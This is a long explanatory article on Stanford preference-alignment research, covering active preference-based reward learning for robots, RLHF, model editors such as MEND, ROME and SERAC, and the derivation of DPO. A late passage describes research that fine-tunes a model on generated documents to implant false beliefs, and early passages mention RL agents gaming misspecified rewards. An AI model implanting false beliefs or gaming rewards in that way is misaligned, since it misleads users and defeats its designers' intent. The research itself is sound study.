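# Direct Preference Optimization and preference-based alignment research at the Stanford AI Lab

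## Learning a robot's reward from human comparisons, 2017 to 2022

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell, Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn published it at Stanford University in 2023. It is part of wider Stanford research on making machines do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. Dorsa Sadigh's group worked on this problem for robots, and Mitchell and colleagues developed ways to correct single outputs of a trained language model. The robot work came first and already contained several of the ideas DPO uses.

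A *reward function* gives each behaviour a number, higher for what people want more. A *policy* chooses the behaviour. A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor readings into movements, and a language model's policy is the model itself, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers. Once engineers have a reward function, standard algorithms can search for a policy that scores well on it. Writing the function is the hard part. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but slid the whole table instead, and a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and spun in circles.

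One way around this is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward function from a person's demonstrations. But few people can steer a robot arm with seven joints well enough to show it the ideal movement, and those who can demonstrate a behavior may not want the robot to copy it. Palan and colleagues point to research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. Comparing is easier than demonstrating, because someone who can't program a good lane change or perform one by remote control can still watch two and pick the better one.

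Two behaviours, together with a label for the one the person chose, make a *preference pair*. To get from such pairs to a reward function, researchers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It makes the chance of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

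A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. People can therefore make mistakes under the model, but they make fewer as the gap grows. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons to train a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to deep neural networks. A policy acted in a simulator or an Atari game, and people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. A separate network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to increase its predicted reward, which produced new behaviour for people to compare. When researchers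 later applied RLHF to language models, they added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

That penalty measures distance using the *KL divergence*, which takes the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old probability, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. If a fair coin becomes one that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms.

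Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons to train policies that nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, though they made only one run per task with real human raters. Atari games were harder, and results after 5,500 comparisons ranged from beating ordinary reinforcement learning on the racing game Enduro to failing to pass the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a task for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and in Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any.

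### Sadigh's method: choosing which question to ask

Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, and on a physical robot each also takes a person's time. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh et al., 2017) focuses on getting as much information as possible from each *query*, a question of the form "which of these two behaviours do you prefer?" Sadigh wrote the paper with Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia at the University of California, Berkeley, and continued this research as a professor at Stanford. Her Berkeley thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), describes the method in full.

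It begins by restricting the reward function to a weighted sum. A *trajectory* is the full course of a movement: the sequence of positions and control actions from start to finish. The designer picks a few measurable features of a trajectory, and the reward is

R(trajectory) = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w_dΦ_d

where the Φs are the features and the ws are weights that differ from person to person. For driving, Sadigh used five features: closeness to the edge of the road, keeping to one lane, speed, heading along the road, and closeness to another car. Learning what someone wants then means finding five numbers.

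The program keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. At the start, every weight vector of length at most 1 is equally likely, so the distribution is uniform over a ball. The program then shows the person two trajectories, A and B, that start from the same situation with the other car moving in the same way. If the person picks A, the program performs a Bayesian update, multiplying the probability of each set of weights by the chance, under the Bradley-Terry model, that someone with those weights would pick A. The query divides the ball with a plane through its centre, with weights that favour A on one side and weights that favour B on the other. Picking A shifts probability from B's side to A's.

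Sadigh and her co-authors had the program show the pair of trajectories that removes the most volume, where volume means the total probability left in the ball before it is rescaled to 1. Since the answer isn't known in advance, the program calculates how much volume each possible answer would remove and searches for the pair that makes the smaller amount as large as possible. Sadigh proves that this is the same as maximizing the probability of the less likely answer. The best query is therefore one whose two answers are equally likely by the program's current estimate, just as a good question in twenty questions halves the remaining possibilities.

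Exact calculation over the ball takes too much computation, so the program samples weight vectors by a random walk (a Metropolis algorithm) and averages over the sample. It then varies the cars' starting positions and steering continuously until it finds a good pair. The method chooses one query at a time without planning ahead, and it provably needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best possible strategy to remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would remove. For 95% of the volume, that is at most about three times as many. The proof ignores sampling error and assumes that the search finds the best pair, which Sadigh acknowledges it may not.

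In simulation, the method had to recover hidden weights from the answers of an ideal user who knew them. It came closer to the true weights than a version that picked driving situations at random or one that searched a fixed list of queries (p < 0.0001 for both). After 200 queries, the distribution over weights was concentrated near the true values. The advantage over the fixed list disappeared when Sadigh let the program choose arbitrary feature differences without having to find cars and steering that would produce them. So building queries from scratch helps because real trajectories are hard to search.

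In the test with people, each participant answered ten queries, starting from a distribution that the researchers had prepared, and then rated the resulting driving. Participants preferred driving based on the learned weights to driving based on altered ones. But most ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh concluded that the study did not yet show that people could use the method to get a car that suited them personally. She attributed this to the features and the simulator.

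### Asking ten questions at a time

The search for each query was slow. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reported an average of 79.2 seconds per query on the driving task and 188.9 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. Erdem Bıyık, then a doctoral student with Sadigh at Stanford, proposed generating queries in batches of ten and updating the distribution only after the person had answered all ten.

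The ten best-scoring queries make a poor batch because they tend to resemble one another, so the person answers nearly the same question ten times. Bıyık and Sadigh tried several ways to make the batch more varied. The one they favoured, successive elimination, starts with the 200 best-scoring queries from a pool of 500,000. It finds the two most similar queries, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

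Time per query fell to 5.5 seconds on the driving task and to about 4 seconds on the other four tasks. Seventy driving questions would then need about six and a half minutes of computing instead of an hour and a half. Part of this gain comes from the pool of queries, which the batch methods sampled in advance, while the older one-at-a-time method ran a new continuous search for each query. Bıyık and Sadigh admit that this biases the comparison, but argue that the older method would be slower even with a pool. The drawback of batches is that later questions cannot use earlier answers from the same batch, and on a simple test system the older method learned more from each query. On two harder tasks, a lunar lander and a ball-tossing robot, the older method did worse than the batch methods, probably because its search got stuck on poor queries.

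Ten people then answered 150 queries each for driving and for ball tossing. About 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving when the researchers fixed the speed and let the program choose only the steering. Most users again had similar driving preferences, with two exceptions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. Users differed more clearly when the task was tossing a ball at two baskets. Some wanted the green basket, some the red, and some preferred a long throw that missed the green basket to a ball in the red one. About 100 queries were enough for this task. The similar weights for driving may therefore reflect people's agreement about driving more than a weakness in the method. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) replaced successive elimination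 with a probability model over whole batches that favours varied ones.

### Questions nobody can answer

The method of choosing queries had a more basic problem. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a query made of two identical trajectories is an optimal solution to the volume-removal problem. The 2017 method maximizes the probability of the less likely answer, so it favors queries whose two answers are predicted to be equally likely. A person shown the same trajectory twice will choose each copy half the time, which meets that criterion but gives no information. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually stopped at a different, locally optimal query before reaching this one.

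Queries whose two options are nearly identical also cause trouble. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. To split the range in half, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody can see.

Bıyık and colleagues use two queries to show the flaw precisely. In their sampled version of volume removal, the program sums the probability of each answer to a query over all sampled weight vectors, then squares the two sums and adds them. It looks for the query with the smallest total.

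- **The query nobody can answer.** Whatever their weights, people choose A or B with probability one half. Each answer's probabilities sum to 50, and the total is 50² + 50² = 5,000.
- **The query everybody can answer.** Someone with any of 50 of the vectors would certainly choose A, and someone with any of the other 50 would certainly choose B. The sums are again 50 and 50, and the total is again 5,000.

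Volume removal therefore ranks the two queries equally, and 5,000 is the lowest total that any two-way query can reach. To separate them, the authors replaced volume with *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. One can write it as a difference of two uncertainties:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

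Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has 0. In the unanswerable case, the two answers are equally likely (1 bit) and would still be equally likely if the person's weights were known (1 bit), so the gain is 0. In the easy case, the answers are also equally likely beforehand (1 bit), but knowing the weights would settle the answer (0 bits), so the gain is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way choice. The method needs no separate bonus for easy questions, and its computation time is of the same order as that of volume removal. Information gain also provides a stopping rule. Each question is assigned a penalty, and the program stops asking when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty.

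In simulations of four tasks, information gain learned the hidden weights faster and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch, a one-armed robot on wheels. For each task, participants answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question.

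People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they could not tell the two options apart, and this difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of the two simulated tasks, they watched one trajectory based on each method's learned weights and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long. So the evidence that easier questions produce a better final result comes from 15 people and two simulations. Those people had also ranked the features by importance beforehand to help keep their answers consistent. This brings their choices closer to the weighted sum the method assumes, and users who skip this step might well answer less consistently.

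### Demonstrations, curved rewards and other answers

Much of the group's other research up to 2022 dropped one or another of the method's simplifications. The standard method starts with a uniform distribution over a ball of possible weights. Palan and colleagues' system, DemPref, instead uses a demonstration to shape the initial distribution, then asks for comparisons. Demonstrations are often clumsy, but they still show roughly what a person wants. With one demonstration and ten queries, DemPref matched the standard method's results after 30 queries on driving, 35 on the lunar lander and 20 on a reaching task with a simulated Fetch robot. On the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, probably because poor demonstrations concentrated the distribution around the wrong weights.

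Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two methods: DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 queries, and inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. The researchers then trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that later became common in RLHF. Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both). The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not try to reach the goal, because its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. However, participants did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.297). Each query took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait.

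A weighted sum of features can fail to represent what a person wants even when the features fully describe the outcome. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, give the example of a robot playing a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the person. Two features, the speed and direction of the shot, fully describe where the ball goes. But a weighted sum of the two can only rise or fall steadily as the direction changes, so it cannot peak at one target, dip at the next and peak again further on. To keep the weighted sum, a designer has to add more features, such as the distance to every target.

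Their alternative is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, but does not fix the shape of the reward function in advance. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the reward, and its uncertainty, at every point, then picks the next query by information gain. The exact update has no closed form, so they approximate it with another Gaussian process. A designer must still choose the features, and there can only be a few because more would require too much computation.

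Another extension, scale feedback, has a person move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory over another, which conveys more information than simply choosing one. *APReL* (2021) presents a software library that collects many of these methods, and lists scale feedback among the newer directions, along with rewards that change over time and rewards with several distinct modes. Bıyık's Stanford thesis, *Learning Preferences* (2022), applies comparison-based learning to tasks ranging from simulated driving to lower-body exoskeletons.

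Most of this work relied on an assumption about how often people choose wrongly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person comparing two options with a reward gap of 10 should choose the worse one about once in 22,000 times. Real people get distracted, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted error rate at 5% or more however obvious the choice. The information-gain method depends heavily on the error model because it uses that model to decide which questions are easy, and *Asking Easy Questions* names this as its main limitation. Simulated users cannot expose the problem when they answer perfectly or with exactly the errors that the program expects, and the studies with real people had only 10 to 15 participants per task.

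The other assumption is that a designer can list the features that matter. Bıyık and Sadigh hoped to learn the features together with the preferences, but warned that this would have to work with few queries. Christiano and colleagues had already avoided hand-made features by training a neural network to compute the reward from raw observations. They used 700 comparisons for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games, while Bıyık and Sadigh needed about 70 for a car with four features. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap gives some idea of how much the hand-made features reduced the number of queries needed.

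## Correcting single outputs of a trained model: MEND, 2021 onward

Sadigh's group asked people what they wanted before training a robot's policy, whereas model editing corrects particular wrong answers from a language model that has already been trained. A model trained in 2019, for example, may still name Theresa May as UK prime minister after Boris Johnson has replaced her. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which adjusts a model's weights to correct one such answer.

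MEND learns from a correct answer that the user supplies, rather than from a preference between two answers. But three of its authors, Eric Mitchell, Chelsea Finn and Christopher Manning, later co-authored DPO, and both methods change a trained model's behaviour while limiting how far it departs from the original model.

The simplest way to fix a wrong answer is to fine-tune the model on the question and its correct answer. Fine-tuning computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. With only one example, the model tends to overfit. It may give the new answer to the exact question but not to a rephrasing, and its answers to unrelated questions may change.

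An edit therefore has three aims. *Reliability* means that the model gives the new answer to the corrected question. *Generality* means that it also gives the new answer to rephrasings, such as "Who is the UK PM?" *Locality* means that its answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, stay the same. *Edit success* measures the first two aims as the model's average accuracy on the corrected question and its rephrasings. *Drawdown* measures the third as the performance the model loses elsewhere, using either the drop in accuracy or the rise in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A perfect editor would have an edit success of 1 and a drawdown of 0.

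### Turning a gradient into an edit

MEND trains small editor networks that turn the fine-tuning gradient into a more precise change to the weights. The size of the gradient makes this difficult. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has a gradient of 100 million numbers, one for each weight. Even the simplest linear editor that took them all as input would need about 2 trillion parameters.

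For a single token (a word or piece of a word), however, the gradient is the outer product of two vectors:

gradient = δuᵀ

Here u holds the layer's 10,000 inputs, and δ holds 10,000 numbers, each giving the effect of one of the layer's outputs on the error. The entry in row i and column j of the gradient is δᵢ times uⱼ. The editor can therefore take 20,000 numbers as input instead of 100 million without losing any information.

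To make an edit, MEND runs the model on the question and the correct answer and records u and δ at each layer it is going to change. The editor network turns them into two new vectors, ũ and δ̃. Their outer product, scaled by a learned step size α, gives the new weights:

W_new = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

When the text has several tokens, MEND does this for each one and adds up the changes. The editor starts by passing its inputs through unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary fine-tuning steps. It also rescales its inputs, which can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. When Mitchell and colleagues edited a small GPT-2 variant, edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.27 without this starting point and to 0.02 without the rescaling.

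Each training step uses a correction, a rephrasing of it and a randomly chosen unrelated input. MEND applies the edit and computes two losses:

L_edit = −log p_edited(correct answer | rephrased question)

L_loc = KL(p_original(· | unrelated input) ‖ p_edited(· | unrelated input))

L_edit is low when the edited model answers the rephrased question correctly. L_loc is the KL divergence between the original and edited models, which is low when the edit has left the unrelated output alone. Training adjusts the editor network to minimize 0.1 × L_edit + L_loc, while the language model stays frozen. Training took less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

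### What MEND achieved in 2021

On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEND reached an edit success of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for fine-tuning and 0.01 for KnowledgeEditor, an earlier learned editor. MEND also raised perplexity less than fine-tuning did (0.031 against 0.125). The corrections in this test were ten-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, sampled from a smaller model, so they had little to do with facts.

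On question answering with the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, MEND scored 0.89 and fine-tuning scored 0.87, and both reduced accuracy on other inputs by less than 0.001. These results fit poorly with the paper's claim that only MEND effectively edits models of more than 10 billion parameters. MEND's lead was much larger on the 2.8-billion-parameter T5-XL, where it scored 0.88 and fine-tuning scored 0.58.

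MEND makes several edits at once by adding their weight changes together. On BART-base, a model with 139 million parameters, edit success was 0.98 for one edit, 0.89 for 25 and 0.67 for 125. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 96% for 25 edits. Editable Neural Networks, the strongest competing method, fell from 0.99 for one edit to 0.35 for 25 and 0.11 for 125.

Edits could also change answers that should have stayed the same. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected a small T5 model's answer about the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also named him as vice president, replacing an earlier wrong answer. They attributed this to the unrelated inputs used in training, which were chosen at random and so rarely resembled the correction. Their tests also did not check whether a model could draw conclusions from an edit, for instance that a prime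 minister is not a private citizen.

### Storing edits as text, or finding where a fact sits

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) presented the same group's next editor, SERAC, in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. SERAC stores each correction as text in a memory and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. For each question, a small classifier estimates the chance that each stored edit applies. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using the question and that edit. Otherwise the original model answers.

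With ten edits to a T5 model, SERAC had an edit success of 0.986 and MEND 0.823. When the questions included true-or-false statements and other consequences of the edit, SERAC scored 0.913 and MEND 0.478. SERAC handled 75 edits with almost no loss, while MEND's drawdown exceeded its edit success. MEND had done far better with 75 edits in 2021, scoring 0.78, but that test used a different model and an editor trained on batches of 75 edits, while the editors in the later test were trained on batches of one or ten. SERAC's drawbacks are that it needs a dataset of example edits for training and that its memory grows with every correction.

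Mitchell and colleagues also tried retrieving the stored edit and adding it to the original model's input. Edit success was only 0.487, even on the easier questions. The T5 model often failed to use the retrieved text, though newer models are much better at this.

Other researchers looked for the weights that hold a particular fact. ROME, the method introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats a weight matrix W inside the model as a lookup table. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) illustrates this with the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of". The vector entering W is a key, k, and the vector leaving it is a value that leads the model to answer "France". To change the answer to "England", ROME finds a new value, v, that produces it, then adds to W a matrix Δ, the outer product of two vectors, chosen so that (W + Δ)k = v.

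ROME edits one fact at a time and was meant as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the idea to about 100 times more edits than other methods could handle. Its method, MEMIT, replaces ROME's exact equation with a least-squares fit, then spreads the changes over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that the least-squares fit lets MEMIT solve for a whole batch of edits at once. With either method, teaching a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple doesn't teach it that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook, which takes a separate edit.

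### Realistic tests

By 2025, published methods routinely scored around 96% on editing benchmarks. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six of them on questions the models had actually answered incorrectly, drawn from three standard question-answering datasets. The average success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%.

Most of the gap came from how researchers had scored edits. Many used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token during the test, so a wrong token doesn't affect the ones after it. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. A model that wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name indefinitely, or added something false, got full marks. With Llama-3-8b, ROME's score fell from 0.954 to 0.478 when the only change was to let the model end its own output.

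Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 edits one after another, as someone maintaining a model would have to. The table shows accuracy on the corrected questions for Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added modules.

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.531 |
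| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.001 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.002 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.195 |

Fine-tuning, the baseline that MEND was designed to beat, held up best over the 1,000 edits, but its locality score afterward was only 0.072.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, propose an explanation for these collapses. Each layer of a model represents its input as a vector. Across many inputs, these vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the spread in the widest direction is about 128 million times the spread in the narrowest. A shift that is negligible in the first direction can therefore be enormous in the second:

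relative change in direction k = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Here cₖ is the shift that the edit causes, and σₖ/√n is the normal spread in that direction over n inputs. The shifts from successive edits can add up. Larger relative changes were associated with lower reliability for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but the correlation was weak and not significant for AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to avoid disturbing existing knowledge. Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis, and the AlphaEdit result suggests it is incomplete.

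Some recent editors do remain reliable over long sequences of edits. In *MEMOIR* (2025), the method of that name had a reliability of 0.92 after 7,000 edits, compared with 0.02 for AlphaEdit and 0.00 for MEMIT, and its reliability was still 0.87 after 15,000. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance for up to 2 million edits but does not test the model's general performance at that scale. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues attribute the stability of such editors to a shared technique, which is to rescale gradients using statistics that are updated as edits accumulate. They report that performance collapses immediately without it.

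A model can retain its edits and still suffer damage that the usual measures don't detect. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the models fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while their edit success stayed at 1.00. A more cautious method left the MMLU score intact but made the model worse at judging which retrieved documents to believe, even about unedited facts.

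Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether edited models would both write the new answer and pick it from a list. After 1,000 edits with UltraEdit, which three of these researchers had helped create, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the new answer 58.5% of the time but picked it only 37.3%, barely more than the 33.7% before editing. With AlphaEdit, the model picked the new answer 79.4% of the time, but its scores on general benchmarks fell steadily. When the researchers used AlphaEdit to overwrite the facts with false ones and then restore them, the model picked the restored answers only 56.8% of the time.

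### Reasoning from a new fact

Someone who learns that Keir Starmer is prime minister can also say which party the prime minister belongs to. MEND's training rewarded only correct answers to rephrasings, not inferences like this one. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) kept MEND's way of transforming gradients but edited lower layers and trained the editor on questions that combine the new fact with something the model has already learned.

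PropMEND raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 9.2% to 22.4% on questions whose answers did not appear in the new fact. The next-best editor, MEMIT, reached 12.7%, and standard MEND 8.2%, slightly below the unedited model. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%, but PropMEND did better than the prompt on questions whose answers should not change (35.4% against 28.7%). A second test, built around facts the model knew well, showed that the editor had mostly learned to handle particular kinds of question. Accuracy was 64.0% when the people, places and relations resembled those in the editor's training, and 17.7% in the hardest case, when they did not.

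### What replaces weight editing

For facts that change often, retrieval is now the better-supported approach. A retrieval system keeps the new facts as text, finds the ones relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. Ren and colleagues compared a simple retrieval system, SCR, with nine editors that change or add parameters, and SCR beat them all. On a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SCR averaged 60.2 out of 100 over four measures after successive edits, compared with 24.2 for AlphaEdit and 0 for MEND. MEND also reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems to zero after ten edits. Retrieval makes each answer slower, whereas an edited model runs at its original speed. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from 506,035 questions about real changes to Wikidata. They also found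 that retrieval could outperform specialized editors, as could continued fine-tuning combined with merging the weights of different model versions.

Fine-tuning has also recovered some of its reputation. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that faulty implementations had made it look weak. The paper reports that a corrected version, applied to carefully chosen layers, beat the leading editing methods and scaled to 100,000 edits and to 72-billion-parameter models.

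Training on many documents works better than a small edit for making a model treat new information as its own knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They used three methods: a persuasive prompt, a small edit with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it defended the fact in an argument. The model edited with AlphaEdit did poorly on both tests. The prompted model used the facts but often gave them up under pressure. The model trained on documents usually used and defended the facts, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on the claim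 that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used the law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

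## Direct Preference Optimization: the derivation and first experiments, 2023

MEND changes one answer at a time. In early 2023, researchers mostly used RLHF to change how a language model answers in general. The form they used goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). It usually began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good example answers. The SFT model then generated pairs of answers for people to compare. The reward model was often a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO trained the SFT model to get high scores from the reward model.

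PPO required a lot of memory and computation. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) count at least four models in use at once: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT model (the *reference model*), and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. PPO needed more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. They estimated that a Llama model with 7 billion parameters would need 220 gigabytes. Each of their GPUs had 80, so they never ran the full version. Instead, they ran a lighter version that trained only small add-on weights. In that version, running the models took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds spent on each sample, and updating the weights took the rest.

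Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model, a critic or sampling during training. The machine learning conference NeurIPS named the paper one of two runners-up for its main outstanding paper award, according to Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*. Finn, who co-wrote the paper, sat on the six-person awards committee, and the organizers wrote that they took conflicts of interest into account.

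### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

In RLHF, PPO searches for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer generated by the policy π, r is the reward, and π_ref is the reference model. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to its training data. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients cannot flow from the reward of a sampled answer back into the policy. Researchers therefore used reinforcement learning.

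The best policy for this objective has an exact formula, which earlier researchers had already derived:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's probability under the reference model gets multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this policy is the best one, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

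β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when π and π_opt are identical, so π_opt is the only optimal policy.

The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can add up Z(x) for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

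r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

An invented case with only three possible answers shows what this does. Beta is 0.1.

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Reward | Probability under π_opt | β log (π_opt / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.28 | −0.077 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.123 |

C has the highest reward but isn't the most likely answer, because the reference model rarely gave it. With a beta of 1, the best policy would stay much closer to the reference model, with probabilities of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. The last column contains the original rewards, each lowered by β log Z(x), which is 0.077 for all three answers because Z depends only on the prompt.

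This is why the incomputable term drops out. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and when both answers respond to the same prompt, subtracting one reward from the other cancels β log Z(x). What remains is an expression for human choices in terms of two language models' probabilities. DPO puts the model in training, π, in the place of π_opt and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

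L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the *margin*.

Computing the loss for a preference pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two answers under each of the two models. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The paper's code for the loss is about ten lines long. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for data in which people rank several answers instead of choosing between two.

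The preference pairs should come from the reference model, but researchers want to reuse public datasets whose answers were generated by some other model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using it as the reference model, so that the reference model is closer to the data.

### One preference pair, step by step

Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so all the log-ratios are 0 and the margin is 0. The predicted chance that a person picks the preferred answer is therefore 50%, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

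Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +2 and lowered that of the rejected answer to −1. The preferred answer is about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer is 0.37 times as probable. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3, and the loss is 0.554. The predicted chance of the recorded choice has risen only to 57%. To predict that choice with 95% confidence, the model needs a margin of 3, which means log-ratios 30 apart. With a beta of 0.5, they need to be only 6 apart, so a larger beta lets the model fit the same choices while moving less from the reference model.

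The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

gradient = −β · σ(−margin) · [gradient of log π(y_w|x) − gradient of log π(y_l|x)]

A step against this gradient makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.43 in the example above. For a pair the model ranks badly wrong, with a margin of −3, it is 0.95, and for a pair with a margin of +3 it is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. (An appendix to the paper prints the weight with its sign reversed, which would concentrate training on the pairs it already gets right.)

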